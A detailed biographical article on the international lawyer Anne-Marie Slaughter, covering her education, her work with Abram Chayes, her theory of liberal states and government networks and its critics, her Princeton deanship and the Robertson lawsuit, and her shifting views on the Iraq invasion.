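# Anne-Marie Slaughter: Her Career in Law, Government and Think Tanks

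## Education, law teaching and honours

Anne-Marie Slaughter (born 27 September 1958) is an American scholar of international law and international relations. She taught law at the University of Chicago and at Harvard, was dean of Princeton's school of public affairs, and headed Policy Planning, the State Department office that advises the Secretary of State on long-term strategy. She led New America, a think tank in Washington, for almost thirteen years. Many people outside law know her for "Why Women Still Can't Have It All", her 2012 article in *The Atlantic* on careers and motherhood.

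As of December 2026, Slaughter is a senior advisor at New America, a post she has held since 1 July. She was its chief executive until the end of June. On 22 April, the London School of Economics (LSE) announced that she would join in January 2027 and take full responsibility as dean of its School of Public Policy in February (*Anne-Marie Slaughter appointed new Dean of the School of Public Policy*, 2026). Tony Travers is interim dean until she arrives (LSE, *Celebrating Professor Velasco's tenure as Dean*, 2026).

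| Years | Post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 to 1988 or 1989 | Assistant to Professor Abram Chayes | Harvard Law School |
| 1988–1989 | Fellow in International Law | Harvard Law School |
| 1989 or 1990 to 1993 | Assistant Professor of Law and International Relations | University of Chicago Law School |
| 1993–1994 | Professor of Law and International Relations | University of Chicago Law School |
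| 1994–1997 | Professor of Law | Harvard Law School |
| 1997–2002 | J. Sinclair Armstrong Professor of International, Foreign, and Comparative Law | Harvard Law School |
| 2002–2004 | President | American Society of International Law |
| 2002–2009 | Dean, Woodrow Wilson School | Princeton University |
| 2003–2013 | Bert G. Kerstetter '66 University Professor (emerita since) | Princeton University |
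| 2009–2011 | Director of Policy Planning | US State Department |
| September 2013 to June 2026 | Chief executive | New America |
| Since July 2026 | Senior advisor | New America |
| From February 2027 | Dean, School of Public Policy | London School of Economics |

### Princeton, Oxford and Harvard

Slaughter comes from Charlottesville, Virginia. Her father, Edward Slaughter, met her Belgian mother while on a Rotary fellowship in Brussels, according to The Daily Princetonian's *As she transitions out of Princeton, Slaughter '80 remembers undergraduate years* (2013). As a child she divided her time between the United States and Belgium, and she wanted to work in foreign policy from early on. She followed her father to Princeton and its Woodrow Wilson School, now the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs, where she earned her bachelor's degree (AB) in 1980.

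She focused on the Soviet Union there. In an interview for Carnegie Council's *Ethics Matter* (2012), she recalled reading Russian novels, poetry and philosophy because she believed nobody could understand the country without its literature. Reading dissident writers left her with a lasting distrust of the Soviet government. In the summer of 1979 she interned with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, after telephoning almost daily for a month and a half to get the place, and helped prepare questions on the arms-limitation talks with Moscow. Her senior thesis, "Creativity and Change", dealt with the cultural opposition inside the Soviet Union and its implications for American human rights policy. Friends from those years told The Daily Princetonian that she would stay up all night to improve work that was already good, and that she was surprised when anyone disagreed with her.

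Princeton then gave her the Daniel M. Sachs scholarship, which goes to a graduating student who hopes for a career in politics or public service. It paid for two years at Oxford, where she studied relations between Europe and the Soviet Union and earned a master's degree (MPhil) in international relations in 1982. She then went to Harvard Law School and earned her law degree (JD) in 1985.

Slaughter at first saw law as a way into foreign policy. The usual route, as she understood it, was to join a large New York firm, attach oneself to a senior partner and follow that partner in and out of government. *Taking on work-life balance*, a Harvard Law School profile based on an interview with her, reports that she accepted an offer from a New York firm but backed out when she realised that she would be unhappy working on large deals to which she felt no connection. The profile does not name the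 firm, but it may well have been Simpson Thacher & Bartlett, the only New York firm on her 2026 CV. The CV lists Simpson Thacher only as a summer job in 1984, between years of law school, after a similar summer with a Boston firm in 1983. Some biographical accounts say that she began her career at Simpson Thacher, but they appear to be wrong.

Slaughter also had a practical reason to pursue a doctorate. She needed an income, and re-enrolling at Oxford made her eligible for a predoctoral fellowship. Her DPhil dissertation was titled "Conceptions of the German Question in West German Domestic Politics, 1975–1985". In those years, the German question was whether and on what terms the two German states might reunite. She finished in 1992, nearly two years after reunification.

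Both dissertations examine politics inside a state (Soviet dissidents, West German party politics) for its bearing on relations with other states. Her later theory of international law reflects the same habit of mind, though it would be too much to read that theory into two student theses. Although three of her four degrees are in international relations or public affairs, she told The Daily Princetonian in 2013 that law was her "home discipline" and that she thought differently from political scientists and economists.

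### Chayes and the Nicaragua case

Abram Chayes, a Harvard professor who had been the State Department's chief lawyer under President Kennedy, led Slaughter to become an international lawyer. As an undergraduate she had read his book on the role of law in the Cuban missile crisis, and she went to Harvard wanting to study with him. She told the Carnegie Council that he shaped her career more than anyone else. When Chayes died, she told The Harvard Crimson that he could leave a class enthusiastic about even a very dry topic.

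Slaughter worked as his assistant from 1984, while she was a student. By her account, she worked on litigation involving Nicaragua, the Philippines, Egypt and the Marshall Islands, and edited materials on strategic weapons and for a course on international legal process. She also assisted Hal Scott, another Harvard professor, on banking law, and was a fellow at Harvard's Center for International Affairs in 1985–86.

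The Nicaragua case mattered most. In April 1984 Nicaragua's government sued the United States for mining its ports and supporting the contras, the rebels fighting to overthrow it. It brought the case to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court in The Hague that hears disputes between states. In June 1986 the judges held that the United States had used force unlawfully and violated Nicaragua's sovereignty, and they rejected the American plea of collective self-defence. For a young international lawyer, the case tested whether law could bind a superpower, because the United States had withdrawn from the proceedings in January 1985 and then ignored the judgment.

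Chayes was also in an awkward position, because he was now arguing against the government he had once advised. In 1985, Menn reported in *Law Prof Prosecutes U.S. at World Court* that Chayes and five others had argued Nicaragua's side in The Hague. Slaughter remembers that he took a great deal of criticism for it and defended himself by saying there was nothing wrong with "holding the United States to our own highest values". She has said that this attitude shaped her view of foreign policy.

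Slaughter played a small part in the case. The Carnegie Council's interviewer introduced her as having represented Nicaragua alongside Chayes, but she replied that she was a law student, so nobody minded that she was on the case. In her CV she lists "legal assistance", the work of a research assistant rather than counsel.

She saw the outcome as a lesson in how law and politics are intertwined. In her account, Nicaragua was vindicated in world opinion. It also gained some material benefit after a change of government, she said, because its new leaders still held a binding judgment and the United States met part of the claim without admitting it. According to the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, the judges ordered reparation but never fixed an amount, and in September 1991 Nicaragua told them that it did not wish to continue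 the case. The United States welcomed the decision and the case ended. The vindication is a matter of record, but the court's account neither supports nor contradicts her claim about the payment, which she offered as a guess about what government documents would show once released.

After a few years Chayes suggested that Slaughter think about teaching. She had never pictured herself in what she called "the quieter life of a scholar", but as a law professor she could write and still take part in public policy, which persuaded her.

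### Chicago and Harvard

Slaughter began teaching at the University of Chicago Law School in 1989 or 1990. She gave the earlier year in her 2018 CV and the later one in her 2026 CV, where she also moved the end of her work for Chayes from 1988 to 1989. The 1989 start seems more likely, because her Harvard fellowship ended that year and starting in 1990 would leave a gap that she does not account for. She taught transnational law, which covers dealings across borders, and civil procedure, the rules for conducting lawsuits between private parties. Chicago made her a full professor in 1993, and she also spent the spring term of that year at Harvard as a visitor.

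Harvard hired her permanently in 1994. Slaughter's CV dates her J. Sinclair Armstrong chair from 1994 to 2002, and other biographies repeat this. Harvard Law School lists her as Professor of Law from 1994 to 1997 and as Armstrong Professor only from 1997. The school's dates are the ones to use, because it made the appointments and distinguishes two titles that her CV combines. Her CV also lists her as director of graduate and international legal studies from 1997, but the school lists her as co-director for the first year and sole director from 1998 to 2002.

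Her courses at Harvard were closer to her research than those at Chicago had been. Besides civil procedure, she taught "International Law and International Relations", which combined her two fields, and "International Litigation in Domestic Courts". She was also faculty director of the Harvard Colloquium on International Affairs from 1999, and in her last year she held a professorship at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government.

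The American Society of International Law, the main professional body in her field in the United States, elected Slaughter its president in 2002. Newly elected, she presented the prize for the year's best student article at its annual dinner on 15 March to William Burke-White, a third-year Harvard student (Harvard Law School, 2002). Burke-White had applied liberal theory, the approach that made her name, to the law on amnesties, and he later wrote several articles with her. Princeton named her dean of the Woodrow Wilson School that spring, so her two years as president of the society coincided with her first two as dean.

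She told The Daily Princetonian that she had gone to Princeton for the deanship, not to teach foreign policy, and that without the offer she would probably have stayed at a law school. Princeton has no law school, and she never found a scholarly community there to replace the one she had left. Since leaving Princeton for New America, she has taught part-time at Arizona State University from 2020 to 2022, at Columbia in the first half of 2024, and now at the European University Institute, where she teaches a course on collaborative leadership "in a Networked World".

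### Honours

Slaughter published her early articles as Anne-Marie Burley, and the American Society of International Law lists her among its prizewinners as "Anne-Marie Slaughter Burley". She twice won the society's Francis Deák Prize, which honours a younger author for an article in the *American Journal of International Law*. The first award, in 1990, was for a study of the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American federal courts over certain breaches of international law. The second, in 1994, was for "International Law and International Relations Theory: A Dual Agenda", which set out her programme for bringing the two disciplines together. In her CV she describes the 1994 prize as shared with Steven Ratner, whom the society honoured for a separate article on the Cambodian peace settlement.

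Two learned societies have elected Slaughter a member. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Anne-Marie Slaughter* gives the year of her election as 2002 and her specialty as law, which she also considers her field. The American Philosophical Society elected her in 2011.

In 2007 the University of Virginia and the Thomas Jefferson Foundation gave her the Thomas Jefferson Medal in Law. The medal was for excellence in the field of law, according to *Anne-Marie Slaughter*, an author note from her publisher, Hachette Book Group. She received the Secretary of State's Distinguished Service Medal in 2011, the year she left the State Department. Her CV doesn't give the reason, but it was most likely her leadership of the first Quadrennial Diplomacy and Development Review (QDDR), the department's strategy review published in December 2010. Harvard Law School counts the review among Hillary Clinton's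 main initiatives as Secretary of State. In 2012 the American Bar Association gave her its Louis B. Sohn Award for public international law.

Slaughter herself is the main source for her more recent honours. She lists the Berlin Prize of the American Academy in Berlin for 2023 and the rank of knight in France's Legion of Honour for 2024, but gives no reason for either. Princeton University's *Biography* of her includes both without dates. The Berlin Prize is a residential fellowship for American scholars, writers and artists, so it supports work in progress rather than rewarding a finished book. Harvard Law School's Center on the Legal Profession gave her its Award for Global Leadership in 2024. She also has more than a dozen honorary degrees and fellowships, including doctorates from Miami (2006), Warwick (2013), Tufts (2014) and the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam (2020).

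## Her theory of international law and government networks

The article that won Slaughter her second Deák Prize concerned two groups of scholars who studied the same treaties and organisations but rarely used each other's work. International lawyers studied what the rules were, while scholars of international relations, a branch of political science, studied why states behaved as they did. For most of the Cold War, the leading school of international relations scholars, the realists, thought that rules had little influence on how states behaved. They treated each state as a single actor pursuing its own interests in a world with no government above it, and expected it to keep a treaty only as long as the treaty suited it.

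### Joining two disciplines

American lawyers had two main answers to the realists, according to Schleicher's *Liberal International Law Theory and the United Nations Mission in Kosovo*. At Yale, Myres McDougal and Harold Lasswell recast law as a way of making policy, while Louis Henkin and others at Columbia defended it as a set of norms that let very different states live together in peace. Neither approach offered much to political scientists looking for causal explanations. Slaughter Burley's *International Law and International Relations Theory* (1993) began with the legal scholar Richard Falk, who in 1968 had hoped to free his discipline "from a sense of its own futility". She thought events had freed it by 1992, when international rules and organisations were more visible, and arguably more effective, than at any time since 1945.

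By then, some political scientists, known as institutionalists, accepted the realist picture of states as selfish and unitary but argued that such states still gain from common rules, much as rival firms gain from contract law. Kenneth Abbott, an American law professor, urged lawyers in 1989 to learn this theory. In *International Law and International Relations Theory*, a 1998 sequel to her article, Slaughter, Tulumello and Wood credited him with the call for a "joint discipline". The theory offered lawyers an explanation of why states make law at all, and lawyers could teach political scientists how courts, constitutions and commercial rules work from the inside, which realists had never needed to know.

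Slaughter thought that institutionalism explained treaties well but did poorly on much else. It had no place for law between a state and private people, or among private people in different countries, although trade and travel were creating more of this law. It also could not explain the "democratic peace", the finding that democracies almost never go to war with one another. She proposed adding a third theory, taken from the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik. In his version, individuals and private groups are the basic actors in world politics, every government represents some section of its society, and a state's aims abroad depend on whom its government represents. Political scientists call this theory liberal, but the word here describes a method, which scholars can also apply to dictatorships.

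She also recognized that her theory was more complicated than realism and institutionalism, since it requires analysts to study every country's domestic politics. To justify the extra work, it would have to explain more than those simpler theories, and in the article she left open how often it would.

Her work with Walter Mattli on the European Court of Justice, also from 1993, gives an idea of what she hoped for. A trader who believes that a national rule breaks European law sues at home. The national judge refers the question to the court in Luxembourg and applies its answer in an ordinary domestic judgment. A government that might ignore an international court then has to defy its own judges. A realist looking only at governments would miss most of this process, and a lawyer could not learn from the judgments alone why the trader and the judge took part.

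### A world of liberal states

Slaughter's liberal theory began with a puzzle in American law. Under the act of state doctrine, American courts decline to judge the validity of what a foreign government does on its own territory. In a 1992 article, she noticed that courts had applied the doctrine to Cuba, Libya and the Soviet Union, among others, but were willing to examine or override the laws of Britain, Canada or Japan. They seemed to defer more to hostile governments than to friendly ones. She explained this by arguing that democracies share a "zone of law", where a conflict between two countries' laws is only a legal problem and nobody fears it will lead to war. Dealings with other states belong to a "zone of politics", which judges leave to diplomats.

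Three years later, in "International Law in a World of Liberal States", she turned this into a general theory by asking what international law would look like if every state were liberal. She defined a liberal state as one with representative government, a market economy based on private property, and constitutional protection for civil and political rights.

Slaughter argued that liberal states would be at peace with one another, so military security would no longer crowd out other business. Their citizens and companies would trade, invest and move across borders in great numbers, and each dealing might fall under the laws of two or more countries. Regulators and courts would have to sort out the overlaps directly with their foreign counterparts, because no foreign ministry could handle the volume. Foreign and domestic policy would then merge. Slaughter concluded that lawyers should stop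 picturing the state as one body with one voice and see it as "disaggregated", a set of separate institutions that each regulate and represent the public and deal with their counterparts abroad. Sovereignty would have to change to match, with each state owing others a duty not to interfere with the basic work of their courts, legislatures and executives.

Schleicher objects that this applies a very American idea, the separation of powers, to the whole world, including democracies where parliament is supreme. The objection seems right about the new rule of sovereignty. It weakens the rest of the theory less, since British and German bank supervisors also telephone their foreign colleagues.

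José Alvarez, an American international lawyer, made the most sustained attack in "Do Liberal States Behave Better?" (2001). He disputed both the claim that liberal states make more law with one another than other states do and the democratic peace itself. He accused Slaughter of relying on selected, very recent evidence and passing over "notorious counterexamples". Even if the democratic peace is real, he argued, scholars do not agree on its cause, so they cannot safely extend the pattern from war to law. He also feared the theory's political use, because a government that believes it belongs to a law-abiding club may feel free to ignore the law, or even go to war, when it deals with outsiders.

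The United States supplies awkward counterexamples to Slaughter's theory. It walked out of the Nicaragua case, on which she had worked, though she could have placed that dispute in the zone of politics. She could not do the same with the LaGrand case, because Germany and the United States were both liberal states by any definition. In 1999 Arizona executed Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, although the International Court of Justice had ordered a stay. The American authorities had not told him of his right to consular help. The treaty was clear, and the court later ruled against the United States. Harold Koh, another American international lawyer, pointed out that states of every type, not only liberal ones, keep the rules of international commerce quite faithfully. He added that countries such as Poland, Chile and South Africa had moved between dictatorship and democracy partly under pressure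 from international law, so the type of state that the theory treats as a cause of compliance may itself be partly an effect of the law.

Slaughter had published her best answer to Alvarez before he wrote. In a 1997 article on international courts, she and Laurence Helfer called the link between liberal democracy and effective courts complex and contingent, and accepted that an undemocratic state may contain institutions that behave in liberal ways. Schleicher also defends her, arguing that she was describing a recent and uneven change, so older counterexamples do not refute her. Both replies save the theory by making it more modest, because if liberal states only tend to behave differently, and only recently, there is no sharp border between the two zones.

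The modest version of Slaughter's theory has held up fairly well. Tom Ginsburg, a law professor at Chicago, later found that democracies make heavier use of treaties and international courts. *Democracies and Nondemocracies*, a review of Ginsburg's work, describes Ginsburg's aim as less ambitious than Slaughter's and calls Alvarez's challenge to the idea that democracies behave better very convincing. *Russia-Ukraine War and the Seeds of a New Liberal Plurilateral Order* sorted United Nations members by a standard democracy score and concluded that liberal democracies had responded differently from autocracies to the invasion of Ukraine. This gives Slaughter some support, but many of those democracies are also American allies, and it is easier for a state to condemn an adversary's breach of the law than to obey a ruling against itself.

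Other critics focused more on whom the theory served than on the evidence for it. The Finnish lawyer Martti Koskenniemi thought a joint discipline of this kind was bound to help justify American hegemony. Suh (2002), in *Situating Liberalism in Transnational Legal Space*, reports that Slaughter called such criticism the "sharpest challenge" to her view of networks. Suh finds her defence unsatisfying, but also thinks Koskenniemi's account is too simple for the way law now crosses borders. Kratochwil (2010), in *How (Il)liberal is the liberal theory of law?*, complained that she offered largely technical solutions and so missed what law means to the people who live under it.

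### *A New World Order*

By then Slaughter had changed the emphasis of her work. In "The Real New World Order", a 1997 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, she dismissed the hope that the United Nations would lead a world of central rule-making as "infeasible at best and dangerous at worst". She was just as sceptical of writers who thought that companies and campaign groups were taking over from governments. She argued that states were keeping their power but using it through individual institutions, such as courts and agencies. She also stopped drawing a sharp line between liberal states and others. In her view, contact with foreign counterparts could strengthen a court or an agency in an undemocratic country, and such a country might in time become democratic one institution at a time. Schleicher calls this a dramatic step away from her earlier work and can find no source for it in the political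 science she had usually relied on.

Slaughter set out her theory in full in *A New World Order* (2004). The book starts from what she called the paradox of globalisation: people need more government at a global level because their problems cross borders, but they do not want to hand power to a distant world authority. Her solution was government networks, in which officials who do the same job in different countries are in regular working contact, often without a treaty. In *Accountability in Global Governance Through Transnational Networks* (2004), Slaughter contrasts these networks with the older model, in which unitary states negotiate formal agreements and carry them out from the top down, with much attention to verification and enforcement.

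Most of the networks in the book are horizontal, joining officials of equal standing, such as securities regulators or constitutional judges. Vertical networks are rarer and join national officials to a body above the state, as when a national judge refers a question to the European Court of Justice. Slaughter also sorted networks by what they do. Officials may exchange information and experience. They may help each other enforce the law, for instance when one country's regulator obtains bank records for another's investigation. Or they may harmonise their rules, which causes most of the controversy.

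The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision shows how harmonisation works. The central banks of ten leading economies set it up in 1974, after the failure of a German bank, Herstatt, caused losses abroad. It has no founding treaty, and its decisions have no legal force. In 1988 its members agreed on how much capital a bank should hold against losses. They gave each type of asset a risk weight: zero for lending to the government of a rich country, 50 per cent for a home mortgage and 100 per cent for a loan to a company. A bank's capital had to equal at least 8 per cent of the weighted total.

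A bank with $100 million in each of these three assets would have a weighted total of $150 million (0 + 50 + 100) and would need $12 million of capital. At least half of that had to be of the safest kind, mainly shareholders' money. The supervisors then put the standard into effect at home with the powers they already had. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the other banking agencies issued regulations, while members of the European Community worked through directives. No legislature ratified the accord as a treaty, yet more than a hundred countries eventually adopted some form of it.

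In Slaughter's view, officials who work in this way do not give up sovereignty. She drew on her former teacher Abram Chayes and his wife and co-author, Antonia Chayes, who had argued that a modern state shows its sovereignty by being a member in good standing of the bodies that run international life. On this view, a bank supervisor excluded from the Basel Committee has less power over banks at home than one who belongs to it.

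### Who controls the officials?

The speed of the Basel process also troubles advocates of democracy. Supervisors agreed in private on a rule that affected the price of credit for millions of borrowers, and legislatures saw it only when it was nearly finished.

In 1997 Slaughter thought the accountability of government networks was a minor problem, because their members were the same officials who made rules at home and the public could hold them to account in the same ways. She took the problem more seriously in 2004. She proposed, among other things, that networks should publish what they do and that states should treat international work as part of an official's ordinary duties, subject to the usual scrutiny. She also wanted legislators to form their own networks. She conceded in *Disaggregated Sovereignty* (2004) that legislators are the most parochial of officials and that their international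 assemblies had achieved little, but parliamentarians were by then meeting to agree common positions on the death penalty and the environment. Companies and campaign groups could take part too, provided that government networks remained the "accountable core". She added principles of conduct, including a fair hearing for all affected countries and respect for legitimate differences between national laws.

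Kenneth Anderson, an American law professor, reviewed the book for the *Harvard Law Review* in 2005 under the title "Squaring the Circle?" He doubted that effective global governance was compatible with full democratic control at home, and he thought that networks obscured the choice between them without removing it. He argued that if officials stay loyal to their own voters, networks amount to ordinary cooperation between sovereign states and will not govern the world. If officials come to feel responsible to their foreign colleagues or to humanity at large, they will govern more, but voters will lose control of them.

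Slaughter's safeguards answer part of this criticism. Publicity and legislative oversight would help an American senator who wants to know what the Federal Reserve agreed to in Basel. Her proposal to give every official both a domestic and an international role is harder to defend against Anderson, because he feared exactly that kind of divided loyalty. None of these measures does much for people in countries without a seat. In 1988 the Basel Committee had twelve member countries, all rich, and its rules treated loans to rich governments as safer than loans to most others. A Brazilian legislator could summon a Brazilian supervisor, but that supervisor had not taken part in the negotiations. Brazil, China and India joined only in 2009, after a financial crisis that had begun in the rich countries.

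Kosovo is a more extreme case. When the United Nations had to create a government there in 1999, it divided the work among several international organisations. Schleicher argues that the result closely resembled Slaughter's disaggregated state, although he does not claim that her writing caused it. Slaughter assumes that each agency belongs to a state that its people already accept as legitimate. Kosovo had no such state, so the domestic controls she relied on were missing.

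### When interests conflict

Pierre-Hugues Verdier, a specialist in financial regulation, raised a different problem in "Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits" (2009). In Slaughter's theory, officials persuade one another as fellow professionals. Verdier replied that regulators answer to domestic politicians and industries, and that a network has no good way to decide who should bear the cost of a common rule or to punish a member that breaks it. He tested this argument on banking, securities and competition policy.

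Persuasion was only part of the reason for the networks' apparent great success in banking. American banks, under pressure from Congress to hold more capital, complained about Japanese rivals that held less. In January 1987 American and British regulators reached their own agreement, which foreign banks might have to meet to do business in New York and London. This gave Japan and the other countries a strong reason to settle. When the Basel Committee produced a more complicated standard in 2004, the European Union applied it to all its banks, while the United States delayed and required it only of the largest.

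The International Organization of Securities Commissions, which brings together stock-market regulators, had a more mixed record. Its attempt to agree on capital rules for securities firms collapsed in the early 1990s because the American regulator would not accept a lower standard than its own. Its 2002 agreement on sharing information in investigations worked much better, because each regulator can expect to need help catching fraud some day. In the International Competition Network, founded in 2001, competition authorities produced useful recommendations on handling merger notifications, but they have no way to resolve a disagreement when one authority wants to block a merger and another wants to allow it.

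Verdier concluded that networks suit problems on which members' interests already largely align, and that harder conflicts call for treaties, formal organisations or the use of power. This is the most damaging of the criticisms because it draws on Slaughter's own favourite cases. It weakens the claim that networks could be the main structure of world order, but leaves her account of information and enforcement networks mostly intact. It also does not show that treaties would have done better on bank capital, where none was available. After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee again wrote the new capital rules, under pressure from the leaders of the G20, the group of major economies, to produce a result.

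### From description to design

*A New World Order* mostly described networks that officials had already built. *The Chessboard and the Web* (2017), which grew out of Slaughter's lectures at Yale, gives advice on how to build them. The chessboard is the world of rival states, each trying to anticipate the others' moves. Strategists have studied it with game theory since the 1950s, and Slaughter, who admired the economist Thomas Schelling's work on it, wrote an introduction for a reissue of his *Arms and Influence*. The web is made up of connections among people, companies and agencies as well as governments. She argued that foreign policy had no comparable body of strategy for the web.

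Slaughter drew on network science, the study of how the pattern of links in a group affects what the group can do. Her main advice is to begin with a network's purpose and choose its structure to suit. A network for resilience, such as one that helps a city recover from a flood, needs spare links so that people can still reach help when one contact fails. A network for a task needs a small, varied team with a definite job and enough trust to share what it knows. On her account, a diplomat who calls a large conference to solve a problem that needs eight people has chosen the wrong structure. A network for scale, meant to spread something that already works, needs a centre that can pass on the model and keep up its quality while local groups adapt it.

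This is more practical than the earlier book, and it partly answers Verdier, because a designer can choose members whose interests fit the job. But it moves away from the question he pressed, because a government can design a network well and still not know what to do when a necessary member wants the network to fail.

Slaughter had long held that the best-connected country would be the most powerful, and in a 2009 essay she wrote that this favoured the United States. In "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued that links tend to gather around a few hubs, and that a state that controls a hub can spy on others or cut them off, as the United States did when it used its hold on international payments against Iran. Slaughter had treated a central position chiefly as a means of bringing others together, but it can also be used for coercion, which gives countries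 that fear coercion a reason to leave the network or build another.

Slaughter has since applied this way of thinking to artificial intelligence, on which she published a column, "The Intelligence That AI Is Missing", in June 2026. She treats the subject at greater length in "Complexity and the Global Governance of AI", a New America paper of April 2024 that she lists as written with Gordon LaForge, the ecologist Simon Levin and others. They regard AI and the society around it as a complex adaptive system, in which many parts react to each other and small changes can have large, unexpected effects. Since nobody can predict such a system well enough to write complete rules in advance, they recommend arrangements that detect harm early and adjust as they go. Their proposals cover access to AI and the power it brings, stability between states, and liability for damage.

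## Princeton dean and State Department planner, 2002–2011

*A New World Order* came out in March 2004, when Slaughter had been dean of the Woodrow Wilson School for eighteen months. Running the school brought her closer to Washington, and after the invasion of Iraq she wrote less about networks of officials and more about when states may use force.

### Rebuilding the school

Princeton hired Slaughter to strengthen the school's faculty in international affairs. Two of its best-known scholars in the field, Henry Bienen and John Waterbury, had left to run universities, and the school had not replaced colleagues who retired. In Hobson's interview *Coming back . . . as dean* (2003), Slaughter said she wanted to hire five or six people in international relations.

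Princeton University's *Programmatic initiatives by Dean Anne-Marie Slaughter* (2006) lists four faculty appointments made by January 2006. The most prominent was Robert Keohane, a leading institutionalist, whose school of thought Slaughter had found too narrow in 1993. The others were Helen Milner, who studies trade, G. John Ikenberry, who works on American foreign policy, and Thomas Christensen, a specialist on China. Slaughter also brought in former officials to teach, including Joschka Fischer, a former German foreign minister, and Daniel Kurtzer, a former ambassador to Israel. Ollwerther's *Wilson School dean resigns* reports that the faculty grew from 66 to 82 over her six and a half years as dean.

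The school also gained five research centres. The Niehaus Center for Globalization and Governance, which Milner directed, opened in 2004, and a Policy Research Institute for the Region worked on the problems of New Jersey. Slaughter told Hobson that a school of more than 60 scholars from different disciplines could no longer be a single intellectual community, and she hoped that shared projects on topics such as inequality would bring people in different centres together. When she left, her associate dean Nolan McCarty still named the same problem as a challenge for her successor.

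Most of the praise for Slaughter's deanship comes from Princeton's own publications and from people with ties to the school. Her claim that she left Princeton with the strongest international relations group in the country is hard to test. But her appointments are documented, and she made them during a lawsuit that threatened the school's main source of money.

### The Robertson lawsuit

In 1961 Marie Robertson, an heiress to the A&P supermarket fortune, gave Princeton $35 million in stock for the school's graduate programme. The money went into a separate Robertson Foundation, where Princeton appointed four of the seven trustees and the family three. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Interpretations of Robertson Gift Agreement Differ* (2007), the founding document gave the foundation's objective as "to strengthen the government of the United States". The foundation was to do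 this by preparing graduate students for government careers, above all in international affairs.

Members of the family sued in July 2002, two months before Slaughter arrived. They first objected to a plan to let Princeton's own investment company manage the endowment, but soon widened the suit to cover the purpose of the gift. They believed Princeton had never taken seriously the donors' wish to train people for federal service, and they wanted control of the money so they could spend it at other universities. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Judge Rules That High-Stakes Case Against Princeton U. Can Proceed* (2007) reports that the family's expert witness, a former Harvard finance official, found $207 million of spending unrelated to the foundation's mission. That sum would have grown to more than $500 million if it had stayed invested.

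Princeton replied that it had used the gift to build one of the best schools of its kind, and that over four decades it had charged the foundation $235 million less than the terms allowed. It admitted some bookkeeping errors. In March 2007 it returned $782,375 that had supported graduate students in economics, politics and sociology, because it had not properly disclosed the spending. That October, Judge Neil Shuster found that the founding document clearly intended the money for Princeton, but he did not rule out taking it away for the most "egregious and nefarious" conduct.

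Slaughter's best-known programme, the Scholars in the Nation's Service Initiative, was part of this dispute. She announced it in February 2006. According to Princeton University's *Woodrow Wilson School creates 'Scholars in the Nation's Service' program* (2006), students would join in their third year of college, spend a summer as federal interns, work in government for about two years after graduating, and then take a master's degree at the school. If an agency had no money for the post, the scholarship would pay the salary. The first five scholars drew on the earnings from $10 million of Robertson money and $2 million from other donors.

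Government Executive's *Princeton Pushes Public Service* (2006) called the programme "another front" in Princeton's defence against the suit. The claim has some merit. When Hobson asked about the lawsuit in 2003, Slaughter answered that the idea of pure government service had changed, since human rights and environmental groups now did work that only governments used to do. At the launch three years later, she said the private and nonprofit sectors could not substitute for competent government. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A with Anne-Marie Slaughter '80*, she said she had been preaching government service ever since she came to Princeton, and that Hurricane Katrina and Iraq had shown her what incompetent government does. She may well have been sincere, though the timing may also have been convenient. The family's trustees did not oppose the programme itself, since the foundation's board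 approved it unanimously, according to Princeton University's *Wilson School expands Scholars in the Nation's Service Initiative* (2007).

The programme has stayed small. Thirty scholars had worked in federal departments by 2011, according to Princeton University's *At fifth anniversary, SINSI marks success in fostering future policymakers* (2011), and Tomlinson's *Princeton Initiative Aims to Create Career Public Servants* (2021) put the community at about 100 alumni and students. Slaughter also persuaded the Presidential Management Fellows programme, a main route into federal jobs for people with master's degrees, to stop limiting applications to a tenth of each graduating class. This change was less visible but may have mattered as much. In the 2005–06 round, the school put forward 30 students, of whom 23 became semi-finalists.

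The two sides settled in December 2008, a month before the trial. Under the terms set out in Princeton University's *Settlement retains Princeton's control, use of Robertson funds* (2008), the foundation dissolved. Its assets, worth just over $900 million that June, went to a fund that Princeton alone controls and must use for the same graduate programme. The family's charity, the Banbury Fund, recovered $40 million in legal fees. A new family foundation, which prepares students for government service, was to receive $50 million plus interest between 2012 and 2018.

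The money for all this came out of the gift. Ollwerther reports in *Robertson lawsuit settled* that the foundation would also cover about $25 million of Princeton's legal costs, and that interest could add another $10 million. The total of roughly $125 million equals four to six years of the school's earlier drawings from the foundation. By December, the financial crisis had probably shrunk the foundation to about $700 million. Princeton kept control, which it most wanted, but no court ever decided whether it had neglected the donors' purpose. Slaughter called the litigation "long, ugly, completely unnecessary", though the family could point to her new programmes as a sign that something had needed fixing. William Robertson, who led the suit, praised several of them.

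### Iraq: "illegal but legitimate"

On 3 March 2003, a little over two weeks before the invasion of Iraq, Slaughter advised the Bush administration to wait. In Slaughter and Gwertzman's *International Law Expert Says U.S. Should Delay an Iraq Attack* (2003), she estimated that eight in ten international lawyers would consider an attack illegal without clear approval from the UN Security Council. She thought the American case, which rested on earlier resolutions, was arguable but not very strong. She expected another month of negotiation to win the Council over.

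The administration stopped seeking the Council's approval on 17 March. The next day *The New York Times* published Slaughter's article "Good Reasons for Going Around the U.N." She called the new course "illegal but legitimate", the verdict an independent commission had reached on NATO's 1999 war over Kosovo. She suggested that the UN might approve the invasion afterwards, and wrote that everyone involved was "still playing by the rules". Ku (2006), in *Legitimacy as an Assessment of Existing Legal Standards*, thought that many people found this last claim harder to accept than the one about legitimacy, and that "still trying to play by the rules" might have been better wording.

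Slaughter had set three tests for the war's legitimacy: whether the troops found weapons of mass destruction, whether Iraqis welcomed them, and whether the United States and Britain went back to the UN quickly. A year later she concluded that the invasion was illegal and illegitimate. Slaughter's *The duty to prevent* (2004) gives her reasons. The troops had found no weapons. Most Iraqis were glad to be rid of Saddam Hussein, but resistance to the occupation was growing even before the pictures of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib appeared. Washington had returned to the UN only when it could not arrange a political settlement without UN help.

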